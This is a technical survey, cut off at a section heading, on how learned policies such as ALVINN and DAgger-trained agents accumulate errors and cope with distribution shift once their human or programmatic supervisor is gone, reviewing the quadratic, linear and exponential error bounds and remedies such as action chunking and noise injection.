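# How learned policies perform without their supervisor when the environment changes

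## Supervisors, policies and kinds of environmental change

Many machines that act on their own first learned from a supervisor, such as a driver who showed a car how to steer or an operator who scored a robot's attempts at folding a shirt. This training leaves the machine with a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which today is usually a neural network. The supervisor is often absent when the policy is used, and the roads or rooms are rarely quite the same as in training. Imitation learning (learning from examples of good behaviour), reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and robotics all study whether the policy still performs well under these conditions.

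Most of the difficulties appear in an early case. Dean Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van. A person drove the van at about 4 miles an hour for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the person's steering from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image. The network could then steer without the person at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road not used in training.

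### Policies and their scores

The state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the van is, how fast it is moving, how the road bends and how wet the surface is. The network receives only an observation, here the camera image, which does not capture the full state. It outputs an action, here a steering direction. The policy, written π, maps observations to actions. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in one run. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so a half-mile run at 20 miles an hour, which lasts 90 seconds, has a horizon of about 2,250.

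A reward is a number that scores a single step, such as +1 for each step a car stays in its lane and −100 for leaving the road, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Theoretical work on imitation learning mostly uses costs instead. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) assigns each action in each state an expected cost between 0 and 1, and defines J(π) as the total expected cost of a policy π over T steps. A good policy has a high return or, equivalently, a low J. J(π) equals T times the average cost over the states that π itself visits. Those states differ from one policy to another, which causes much of the difficulty in imitation learning.

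### What a supervisor supplies

*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) classifies the ways people train machines by who is in control. The human is in control during demonstrations, control passes back and forth during interventions, and during evaluation the machine acts while the human only judges.

Demonstrations supply the right action for each state the human visited. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict those actions from a recording. ALVINN is closely related, but its network learned while the person was still driving. A supervisor can also provide labels without driving. In DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, the learner drives and the supervisor gives the right action for the states it reached. Once demonstrations and labels stop, the policy has no source of correct actions for anything new. *Mitigating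 Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) notes that a cloned policy can make arbitrary mistakes wherever the expert's data do not cover the situation. Good imitation does not guarantee safety either. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which concerns robot models that turn images and written instructions into movements, points out that imitation reproduces only the behaviour in its data and enforces nothing at the time of use.

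Interventions provide protection at the moment of failure, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) formalised this arrangement for reinforcement learning in *Trial without Error*. The overseer sees the state and the learner's proposed action, and if the pair would be catastrophic, sends a safe action to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty. They remark that frequent blocking essentially changes the game's transition function, the rule by which one state leads to the next. Steering towards the ditch leads to a correction and more road while the safety driver is present, but into the ditch once the driver has gone. For the policy, then, the overseer's departure is itself a change of environment, even if the road is unchanged. It also ends the supply of recovery examples that interventions yield and careful demonstrators seldom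 produce.

Rewards and penalties require the least from the supervisor, who needs to understand the goal but not how to reach it, but they also give the learner less information. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), where 96 robots pool what they learn, the outcome of a run grades the whole execution and gives no target for any single action, so the learner has to find the better action by trial. Waytowich and colleagues note that people judge an action by their current impression of the policy, so a manoeuvre that earned praise early on may draw criticism later. When rewards stop, the policy keeps its learned behaviour but no longer receives the signal that distinguished better actions from worse ones, so nothing prompts it to adjust if, for example, the brakes wear down.

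Current systems combine several kinds of supervision. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let it work while operators took over to correct mistakes and labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. Removing the supervisor can therefore mean withdrawing the demonstrations, the corrections or the labels, and findings about one may not apply to the others.

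### Shift with and without a change in the world

Statisticians call a mismatch between training and use dataset shift, which *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Its example is an email filter that took years to build, during which the spam changed. Covariate shift is the simpler case in which only the inputs change and the right output for each input stays the same. In the van, the input is the camera image and the output is the correct steering, so a network that learned in sunshine and drives at dusk faces covariate shift. If the van moves from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left, the same view of an oncoming car calls for a different response. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues,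 2012) calls this concept shift. The paper proposed fixed definitions because researchers were using the terms inconsistently. One earlier paper defined covariate shift as a change in the relation between input and output, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning, and another gave two conflicting definitions.

These ideas come from classification, where one verdict has little influence on the next input. Steering is different, because it decides what the camera sees next. Amin and colleagues write the probability of a whole run as a product, which for observations o and actions a begins

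p(o₀) × π(a₀∣o₀) × p(o₁∣o₀, a₀) × π(a₁∣o₁) × p(o₂∣o₁, a₁) × …

The driver determines the π factors, and the world determines the p factors. Behaviour cloning learns from runs in which the human supplied the π factors, but in use the network supplies them, so the mix of images changes even if every p factor stays the same. This change is self-induced shift, whereas a change in the p factors is external shift. In practice, the two usually occur together.

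Pomerleau anticipated the self-induced kind of change. Because the human driver kept the van in the middle of the road, the training images would never show the view from the edge, and the network would not learn to steer back. He therefore used software to shift and rotate each image into 14 extra versions, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to 6 degrees off, and computed the matching steering correction for each. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse version of the problem. A human who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a network that receives its own previous action as an input learns to repeat it. This works very well on recorded data, but when the network is driving, one mistaken touch of the brake leads it to brake again, and the car goes on braking. Small errors can compound in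 this way, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

Researchers disagree about why these cloned policies fail. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a policy mistakes a by-product of the expert's decision for a cause of that decision. Spencer and colleagues reply that the experiments hid no relevant variable from the learner, so cloning would succeed with unlimited data from every kind of situation. They attribute the failures to covariate shift made worse by feedback. The first explanation calls for finding out which inputs really matter, by going back to the expert if necessary, whereas under the second, a simulator that shows where the learner ends up may be enough.

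External shift also affected ALVINN. One network was trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the opposite direction. Pomerleau inspected the network and found that it had only weak detectors for the road and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

### Five things that can change

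Testing how a policy handles environmental change requires specifying what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of interaction into five components, each with its own generating rule. Under this taxonomy, a distributional shift requires a change in at least one of those rules.

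| Component | What it determines | A change in the driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The situation in which a run begins | Another road layout, or rain from the first moment |
| Observation | What the sensors deliver in a given situation | A camera with a narrower field of view |
| Dynamics | Which situation follows from a given situation and action | Ice, or random noise on the steering commands |
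| Reward | The score for a given step | A heavier penalty for crossing the centre line |
| Policy implementation | Which action the same trained network puts out | Coarser rounding of the network's numbers to suit a cheaper chip |

Weather that is fixed when the run begins counts as a starting state, while lighting that changes during the run counts as dynamics, although an engineer might class both as "appearance". Noise on the steering counts as dynamics because it enters after the policy has chosen an action. If learning has ended, a new reward changes only what the policy's behaviour is worth, not the behaviour itself. Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish changes between training and use from changes during ongoing learning. A policy without a supervisor mostly faces the first kind.

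Their definition of distributional shift excludes self-induced shift, the gap between the states in the data and the states a learned policy visits. They class this gap as a consequence of learning, since no generating rule has changed. Work on imitation commonly counts it as a distributional shift. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), for instance, calls it covariate shift. The narrower definition is tidier for describing an experiment, but it leaves out the one shift that the supervisor's departure is enough to cause. The wider definition is therefore more useful for studying what a policy can do alone.

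### How severe, and measured against what

A natural measure of severity is coverage, the extent to which the training data include the states that occur in use. Spencer and colleagues express it as a density ratio, which is the frequency of a state under the learner divided by its frequency under the expert, and take the largest value over all states. Suppose the view from a metre off centre makes up one in a thousand training images, but one in twenty images when the network drives. The ratio for that view is 50, which is bad but workable, because the data contain some examples of what to do. If the view never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction for external shift. If contexts arise in use that the expert never faced, no amount of the expert's data can identify the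 right policy.

Mild shift, then, means that training covered most of the states the policy meets in use and that the right actions in them have not changed. Severe shift means that many states are new or that the right actions in them have changed. For camera images, the ratio is useful as a concept but can't really be measured, because hardly any image occurs twice. It also does not match how drastic a change looks to a person. Turning the van round on the same dirt road is a small change to a human driver, but no training image had the ditch on the left. The van still stayed on the road because the network's weak road detectors also worked in the new direction.

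Studies share no common scale for how severe an environmental change is. Wibowo and colleagues warn that labels such as "easy" and "hard" describe the settings of one benchmark and cannot be compared across environments. They also warn that noise with the same standard deviation may not be equally disruptive when applied to observations and to actions. A policy may therefore pass a test that one team calls severe but another would call mild.

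A policy can be scored by its absolute performance or by its regret, the gap between policy and supervisor in the same environment. Suppose a human driver completes 98 of 100 runs on a dry road and the policy 95, while on ice the human completes 70 and the policy 60. The policy's absolute performance has dropped by 35 points, but the human's has dropped by 28, so most of the loss is due to the ice. Regret has risen from 3 points to 10. In the notation of costs, regret is J(π) − J(π*), where π* is the supervisor. (The "no-regret" in the title of Ross and colleagues' paper refers to a different comparison, with the best single policy in hindsight.) The absolute figure is needed to decide whether to let the van out on ice, and the regret to assess what the training failed to pass on.

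Measuring regret requires a supervisor who can still perform the task in the new conditions, and often there isn't one. A policy can also have low regret simply because its supervisor was poor. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations are often imperfect and that a faithful copy inherits the flaws, while a policy trained on rewards can outdo its supervisor and have negative regret. Many experiments instead report the percentage lost relative to the policy's own nominal performance, meaning its score before the shift. A policy can do well on this measure because its nominal score was low. In one driving benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse, the method with the smallest relative loss in hard weather earned only about half the return of the runner-up.

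### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, but it mostly describes the worst cases. Ross and colleagues show that their bound for cloning is tight, so there are problems in which a cloned policy does as badly as the bound allows. We cannot tell from the theorem whether driving a van is one of them.

In simulation, the experimenter chooses which component changes and so knows the cause of any drop in performance. Runs take few resources, and if the supervisor is a program, the experimenter can put it into the changed environment and measure regret directly. However, the test may be too easy. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the simulated benchmarks then common, so those benchmarks could not reproduce the compounding errors that engineers reported from self-driving cars. Robot benchmarks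 with standard disturbances let researchers compare methods, but only on the disturbances included. With language-model agents, whose actions are text and computer commands, a researcher can rebuild a test exactly, but outsiders can rarely tell which situations the training data covered because the data are so vast and seldom public.

Tests on physical robots expose policies to friction, wear and unusual lighting that simulators reproduce only in part. But each run takes time and staff, so trials tend to be few and modest differences between policies are hard to distinguish from chance variation.

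Records from deployed systems contain environmental changes in the proportions in which they actually happen, but the causes are unknown. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which the cause is hard to detect. An agent starts on the left 70 per cent of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera reports "left" 70 per cent of the time in both cases, although two components have changed, and the difference may become detectable only once the agent moves. A deployed system can also still have a supervisor. Saunders and colleagues wrote in 2017 that self-driving cars had human drivers who took control whenever they expected the system to do badly, so an accident-free log from such a car partly reflects the driver's actions.

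## Theory of error growth after the supervisor leaves

Suppose the road, the van and the weather stay as they were in training, and only the human driver leaves. Any loss of performance then comes from self-induced shift, in which the policy's own errors carry it into states missing from the training data. Since 2010, theorists have studied how fast this loss grows with the horizon T. Their theorems give linear, quadratic or exponential growth, depending on what they assume about the supervisor, the learner and the task.

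### The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning

A cloned policy learns from states that the supervisor visited. Let ε be the fraction of those states in which it picks a different action from the supervisor. A theorem that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010, and that Ross and colleagues restate, bounds the total cost of such a policy when each step costs between 0 and 1:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues sketch a short derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), for a supervisor who always acts the same way in the same state. Let ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T be the error rates at each step, again in the supervisor's states, so that ε is their average. Until its first error the policy has acted exactly as the supervisor would have, so it is still in the supervisor's states and these rates apply. The chance that the first error comes at step t is therefore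 at most ε_t. After that the policy may be somewhere the supervisor never went, and the data guarantee nothing about its behaviour there. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t to the end. Adding up the possibilities gives

Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the first error can occur, and the other is the number of steps that error can disrupt. Researchers call this compounding error.

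In a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 1 per cent, the probability that the policy has made no error after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. If it can never undo an error, summing 1 − 0.99ᵗ over the run gives an average loss of about 37 steps. If it undoes every error at once, it loses about 1 step. The bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 steps, the whole run, so it is uninformative at this error rate. The quadratic growth is easier to see at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, where a policy that cannot undo errors loses about 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and about 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss.

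Ross and Bagnell supported their bound with an example in which a policy with error rate ε loses on the order of T²ε. However, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning learns this example perfectly from a single demonstration. The example therefore shows how badly a policy with a given error rate can do, but not whether cloning would ever produce that policy. Rajaraman and colleagues answered this question by constructing harder problems. With N demonstrations and |S| possible states, any learner loses at least on the order of |S|T²/N on some of these problems, because it sometimes reaches a state it never saw in training and never recovers. Cloning achieves this rate, so in the worst case no other method that learns only from recordings improves on it by more than a constant factor.

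### The linear bound for interactive imitation

Ross and colleagues obtained a better bound by measuring the error in different states. Let ε now be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the supervisor in the states that the policy itself visits. Their bound also needs the recoverability, u, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards and acts for the rest of the run. Then

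J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof uses a series of drives in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the supervisor makes the rest. The supervisor drives alone at t = 0, and the learner drives alone at t = T. Raising t by one gives the learner one more decision, which it makes in a state it reached by itself. It gets that decision wrong with probability ε on average, and a mistake adds at most u to the cost. Going from t = 0 to t = T takes T such steps, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the supervisor's by at most uTε.

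The size of u depends on the task. A car that has drifted 10 centimetres towards the kerb needs only a few steps of correction, so u is small and does not grow with the length of the drive. No supervisor can recover a car that has gone over a cliff, so u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. In the 100-step example, a recoverability u of 5 limits the loss to 5 steps if the 1 per cent error rate holds in the learner's own states.

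That proviso matters because the two bounds use ε for different quantities. A cloned policy might disagree with its supervisor in 1 per cent of the supervisor's states but in 40 per cent of the states it reaches on its own, and only the 40 per cent can be used in the linear bound. The linear bound therefore gives no guarantee for cloned policies. It applies to policies trained to act well in the states they reach themselves, and that training requires labels for those states.

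### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' procedure for collecting such labels:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner runs its current policy. For every state it reaches, the supervisor states the right action, although the learner's own action is the one that takes effect.
3. The learner adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
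4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, after which the learner keeps whichever policy did best on validation runs.

The supervisor may also make some of the decisions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not waste labels on states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control from the second round on often worked best.

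After roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies has a total cost of at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states collected. The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss function, a condition that deep network training does not generally meet. The bound also depends on ε_N, so if no policy available to the learner can give the right action in all the collected states, further rounds will not help.

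Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the steering labels. The learner, a linear formula, converted a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes successive policies at random, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

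In a second test, on *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The supervisor, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of getting free when right next to one. Policies trained interactively also got stuck during training, but the supervisor labeled those situations, and the policies learned to jump.

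These experiments show that labeling the states a learner reaches can repair a policy when more demonstrations do not. The learners were much simpler than their supervisors. A linear formula can hardly reproduce a human's play, and the planning program had access to the game's internal state, while the learner worked from features of the image.

Interactive labelling is demanding for people because, as Spencer and colleagues note, they have to give quick steering commands without feeling the vehicle respond. It also does not always help. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues also holds for learners that may query the supervisor during N episodes, so in the worst case DAgger cannot beat |S|T²/N either. This is consistent with the linear bound, because the worst case includes tasks in which a single mistake ruins the rest of the run and u is close to T.

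### Three regimes between the bounds

Spencer and colleagues asked when a learner can do without the interactive supervisor. They assumed unlimited data to separate compounding error from error caused by too few examples, and they distinguished three regimes.

In the easy regime, the supervisor is realisable, meaning that the learner's model can represent the supervisor's behaviour exactly. Enough data then drive ε to zero, and there is no error left to compound. In the hard regime, the supervisor is not realisable and some states that the learner reaches never occur in the demonstrations. Errors can then grow with T²ε, and only further contact with the supervisor brings the growth down to a linear rate. Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The supervisor is still not realisable, but the demonstrations cover every state the learner will reach, at least thinly, so the density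 ratio has a finite maximum C. For a cloned policy in this regime,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

where ε is again the error in the supervisor's states. The first term follows from the linear bound. If no state is more than C times as frequent under the learner as under the supervisor, then an error rate of ε in the supervisor's states can become at most Cε in the learner's, and putting Cε into uTε gives TCuε. Coverage helps only if Cu is smaller than T. In a run of 100 steps with u = 2, a density ratio of 5 cuts the worst case to a tenth of the quadratic bound, while a ratio of 50 brings no improvement.

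Spencer and colleagues propose removing the factor C with a simulator. Their method, ALICE, runs the learner in simulation to see which states it visits, then retrains it on the same demonstrations, with more weight on those that resemble the visited states. With accurate weights, the extra loss is at most uTε, the same as for interactive imitation. Rajaraman and colleagues found independently that knowing the environment's rules reduces the loss. When the learner knows exactly how states follow from actions and the supervisor acts deterministically, their method's loss grows with T to the power 1.5 instead of 2.

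Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong to the Goldilocks regime, but the standard benchmarks were too easy to show this. After 25 demonstrations of Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, the clone scored 5,349 and its supervisor 5,496. The largest gap in their seven tasks was on the four-legged Ant, where the clone scored 3,353 and its supervisor 4,186, and the clone's scores varied widely.

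### Causal confusion or covariate shift

The three regimes bear on the dispute over the car that keeps braking because it has just braked. De Haan and colleagues named this problem causal confusion in a 2019 paper. They said a telltale symptom is that a policy with more information performs worse when inputs shift. As Spencer and colleagues present it, this account treats the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause of the current state and current action that creates a misleading link between the two.

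Spencer and colleagues object that a confounder misleads a learner only if it is hidden. The formal test is whether P(a | do(s)) equals P(a | s), meaning that the supervisor responds to a state the same way whether an experimenter sets it or it arises naturally. Since the disputed experiments hid nothing relevant, Spencer and colleagues attribute the learner's reliance on its previous action to limited data or an overly restricted model. They also used stronger optimisation and different models to repeat experiments in which cloning had reportedly done badly, and got reasonable results.

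This is good evidence against a causal explanation of those experiments, since better training would not have fixed failures that had a hidden cause. But Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning fails even with unlimited data if the supervisor responds to something the learner cannot observe, such as a siren that a camera does not record. Human drivers surely respond to many such things, so failures on real roads may well include both some that better training would fix and some that it would not.

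### When cloning matches interactive methods

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenged the standard reading of the quadratic and linear bounds. For more than a decade, these bounds had been taken to mean that cloning is fundamentally worse than interactive imitation over long horizons. The paper studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for training language models. For each recorded step, the loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to the supervisor's action.

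Their main result for this method makes three assumptions. The supervisor is realisable. The supervisor is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation. And the learner shares parameters across time, which means that one network makes every decision, instead of a separate policy for each step. Let n be the number of demonstrated runs, R the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most

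8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon T does not appear in this formula. If every step can earn up to 1, the maximum total reward R equals T, and the regret grows linearly with the horizon. If the whole run earns a single reward at the end, the regret does not grow with the horizon. The older analysis of cloning had an additional factor of T in both cases.

The proof removes that factor by counting errors per run instead of per step. The policy and the supervisor follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. Moving from the supervisor's states to the learner's therefore doesn't increase this chance. A run with a disagreement loses at most R. A policy that would disagree with the supervisor somewhere in most runs would also disagree with most demonstrations, so n demonstrations are enough to reduce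 the chance of disagreement to about log|Π|/n, however long the runs are.

Suppose training has reduced this chance to 2 per cent. In runs of 100 steps, the policy then loses at most 2 steps on average. If the runs are 200 steps long, but the number of demonstrations is the same and the set of policies is no richer, the chance is still about 2 per cent and the average loss is at most 4 steps. The bound T²ε still holds, but it treats the error per step as fixed, whereas under these assumptions longer demonstrations give the learner more steps to learn from.

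Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this rate in general. They constructed a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a recoverability of 1, in which every method, interactive or not, has a regret of at least a constant times T/n. Interactive methods keep an advantage when the learner uses a separate policy for each step, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' quadratic lower bound, but hardly anyone builds such learners in practice.

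The other two assumptions are harder to accept. Human supervisors rarely act identically in identical situations, and Foster and colleagues show that when a supervisor acts partly at random, a learner may need on the order of T² demonstrations, whether or not it can interact with the supervisor. If the supervisor is not realisable, so that even the best available policy errs at some fixed rate per step, the extra factor of T returns for cloning that minimises the number of mistakes. Cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids this factor only under a stricter condition on how closely the best policy approximates the supervisor.

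Their experiments varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the supervisors were networks that had learned from rewards. Each clone started from random weights but had the same architecture as its supervisor, which guaranteed realisability. Foster and colleagues scaled rewards so that the supervisor's total was about 1 at every horizon. On this scale, regret in Walker2d was largely independent of the horizon, and in *BeamRider* it fell slightly, perhaps because longer runs contain more data. Regret rose slightly with the horizon in a small driving game, and rose more for a language model that had to close sequences of brackets in the correct order. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the supervisor's growing complexity, because longer bracket sequences are harder to complete and a measure of the size of the supervisor's network weights rose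 with the horizon.

The tests confirm that a clone as capable as its supervisor need not perform worse over long horizons, but they do not cover less capable clones, such as the linear formula that steered the racing kart.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' proof requires the policy to match the supervisor's actions exactly in most runs. This is possible with a game controller, which has only a few buttons. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learned network will practically never output exactly the supervisor's angle. It will be off by a fraction of a degree at every step, and how well it drives depends on whether the vehicle's motion damps or amplifies these small differences.

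The size of a policy's accumulated error depends heavily on whether the system shrinks or enlarges existing errors. If the policy adds an error of 1 millimetre at each step and the system shrinks existing errors by 10 per cent per step, the total never exceeds 1 centimetre. If the system instead enlarges errors by 10 per cent per step, a single error of 1 millimetre grows to more than 13 metres after 100 steps.

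*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow even when the supervisor is smooth and deterministic and the dynamics are stable, so that disturbances die away by themselves. For some such problems, if a learner produces a smooth, deterministic policy, its error in use exceeds its error on the supervisor's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Adding random noise of a fixed kind to the policy's actions does not help. The result limits what such a policy can do, so it applies equally to cloning and to methods that learn from recorded rewards.

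The argument uses two possible environments, each with its own dynamics and its own supervisor. Each supervisor keeps its own environment stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which environment it is in. Both environments are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would imitate either supervisor poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two environments, where its small errors grow exponentially.

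Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind for 30 steps. The error of ordinary cloning grew rapidly, and more elaborate policies did better. Taking random actions or no action caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the dynamics may be unstable, so that disturbances grow unless someone corrects them, then on some tasks no method that learns only from the supervisor's ordinary runs can avoid exponential error growth, however sophisticated the policy. They also find that even plain cloning keeps the growth limited if the supervisor's runs are spread out enough around the usual path.

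### Action chunking and noise injection

Robot engineers already used two techniques that turn out to avoid exponential growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why they work and when they fail. Their analysis rests on a precise definition of stability. Take two runs of the same system with states x and x′ and actions u and u′ (here u is an action, not the recoverability). The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, at every step t,

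‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ Cρᵗ⁻¹‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where the sum covers all earlier steps k. The effect of any difference, whether in the starting state or in a past action, thus fades by a factor of ρ per step.

In action chunking, the policy observes the state, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries them all out before observing the state again. If the system is stable without feedback, disturbances fade during each chunk, and the policy cannot amplify its own errors by reacting to them. Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long chunks, the policy's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the supervisor's data, and that this constant does not depend on the horizon. The chunks can be fairly short because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

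In tests on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, policies that carried out slightly longer chunks of actions succeeded much more often. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action did not bring the same benefit, so the advantage comes from acting without feedback. Chunking suits the robot arm because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them and suppresses disturbances. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that has no such controller and is unstable without feedback.

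For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend noise injection, which adds random noise to the supervisor's actions in some demonstrations but records the actions the supervisor intended. The data then include examples of the supervisor recovering from small deviations. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose, but he had to compute the corrections himself. If the dynamics and the policies are smooth and the supervisor can stabilize the system, training on an even mixture of noisy and clean runs limits the error in use to at most a constant times T times the error on the data. Larger noise is better, up to a limit set by the smoothness of the system.

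On HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data in a single batch and never ran the learner. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one was catastrophic. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies reached states of little use. The supervisor must still be present while the noise is applied, and adding noise to a robot's actions during a delicate task may be undesirable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for highly dexterous robots.

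### Interaction for learners that are too small

An interactive supervisor may still help even if noise can replace interaction in continuous control and the logarithmic loss can replace it for realisable supervisors. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) finds that interaction reduces what the learner's model must be able to represent, a benefit that has little to do with the horizon.

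Copying a supervisor's policy includes copying its arbitrary choices. A driver may pass a tree on the left or on the right according to habits too complicated for a small network, even though both routes are equally good. The supervisor's value function is often simpler. It gives, for each state and action, the total reward to expect if the supervisor acts from then on, and for the tree it only has to give both routes the same number. (The recoverability u is the largest gap between the value of the supervisor's action and that of any other.)

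Viano and colleagues designed an interactive method, OVI, that needs to represent only this value function. It builds the policy one step of the run at a time. The learner plays the steps it has already learned, and the supervisor names an action in each state reached. The method then searches for the value function under which the supervisor's actions most outperform the learner's, shifts the learner towards actions with high values, and repeats. The learner never observes rewards.

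Without interaction, a learner may need many demonstrations even when there are few candidate value functions. Viano and colleagues constructed two-step tasks with only two candidates in which any learner restricted to recordings needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. A learner that follows values may choose an equally good action that the supervisor never took, and it then needs to ask the supervisor what to do next because the recordings don't cover that situation.

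In four simulated control tasks, the supervisors were networks with 64 units in each of two layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full size but got worse as the learners shrank, while OVI performed well even at the smallest size. DAgger declined even though it received labels in the learner's own states, so interaction alone is not enough for a small learner that tries to copy the policy itself. However, the number of queries in OVI's guarantee grows with the fifth power of the horizon, and the experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps. Viano and colleagues see a possible use in distillation, in which a small language model learns from a larger one that it cannot fully represent.

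### Which assumption leads to which result

| Source | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A given error rate in the supervisor's states | Loss up to T²ε |
| Ross and colleagues | A given error rate in the learner's own states; recoverability u | Loss up to uTε |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Separate policy for each step; mistakes may be irreversible | T² in the worst case, even with queries |
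| Spencer and colleagues | Supervisor not realisable; density ratio at most C | Loss up to TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Foster and colleagues | Realisable, deterministic supervisor; shared parameters | At most linear in T; queries bring no general gain |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; simple smooth policy; narrow data | Exponential in the worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable system with chunking, or smooth system with noisy demonstrations | Constant or linear factor |
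| Viano and colleagues | Learner can represent the supervisor's values but perhaps not its policy | Queries necessary in general |

All of these results keep the environment fixed, so none of them gives a guarantee under external shift.

The experiments are harder to reconcile than the theorems. Walker2d has continuous actions, and Simchowitz and colleagues argue that the kind of exact matching Foster and colleagues' guarantee relies on is unattainable for such actions when the supervisor is deterministic. The flat regret in that test may therefore have more to do with how well the task tolerates errors than with the theorem. HalfCheetah gave conflicting results. Spencer and colleagues' clone scored 4,605 there, slightly more than its supervisor's 4,487, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that cloning improved markedly once they added noisy demonstrations. Differences in the two teams' supervisors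 or training set-ups could explain the discrepancy. The task alone is thus a poor guide to how fast errors will grow, because growth also depends on the amount and spread of the demonstrations and on the learner's capacity relative to its supervisor's.

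## Theory of what survives a change of environment

If the road ices over after the supervisor has left, the network stays the same, but a given steering command can lead to a different position, and the van may reach states that neither the network nor the supervisor would have reached before. Any guarantee then needs a limit on how much the environment has changed, new information about it, or an assumption about how behaviour carries over to new states.

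### The cost of a small change in the dynamics

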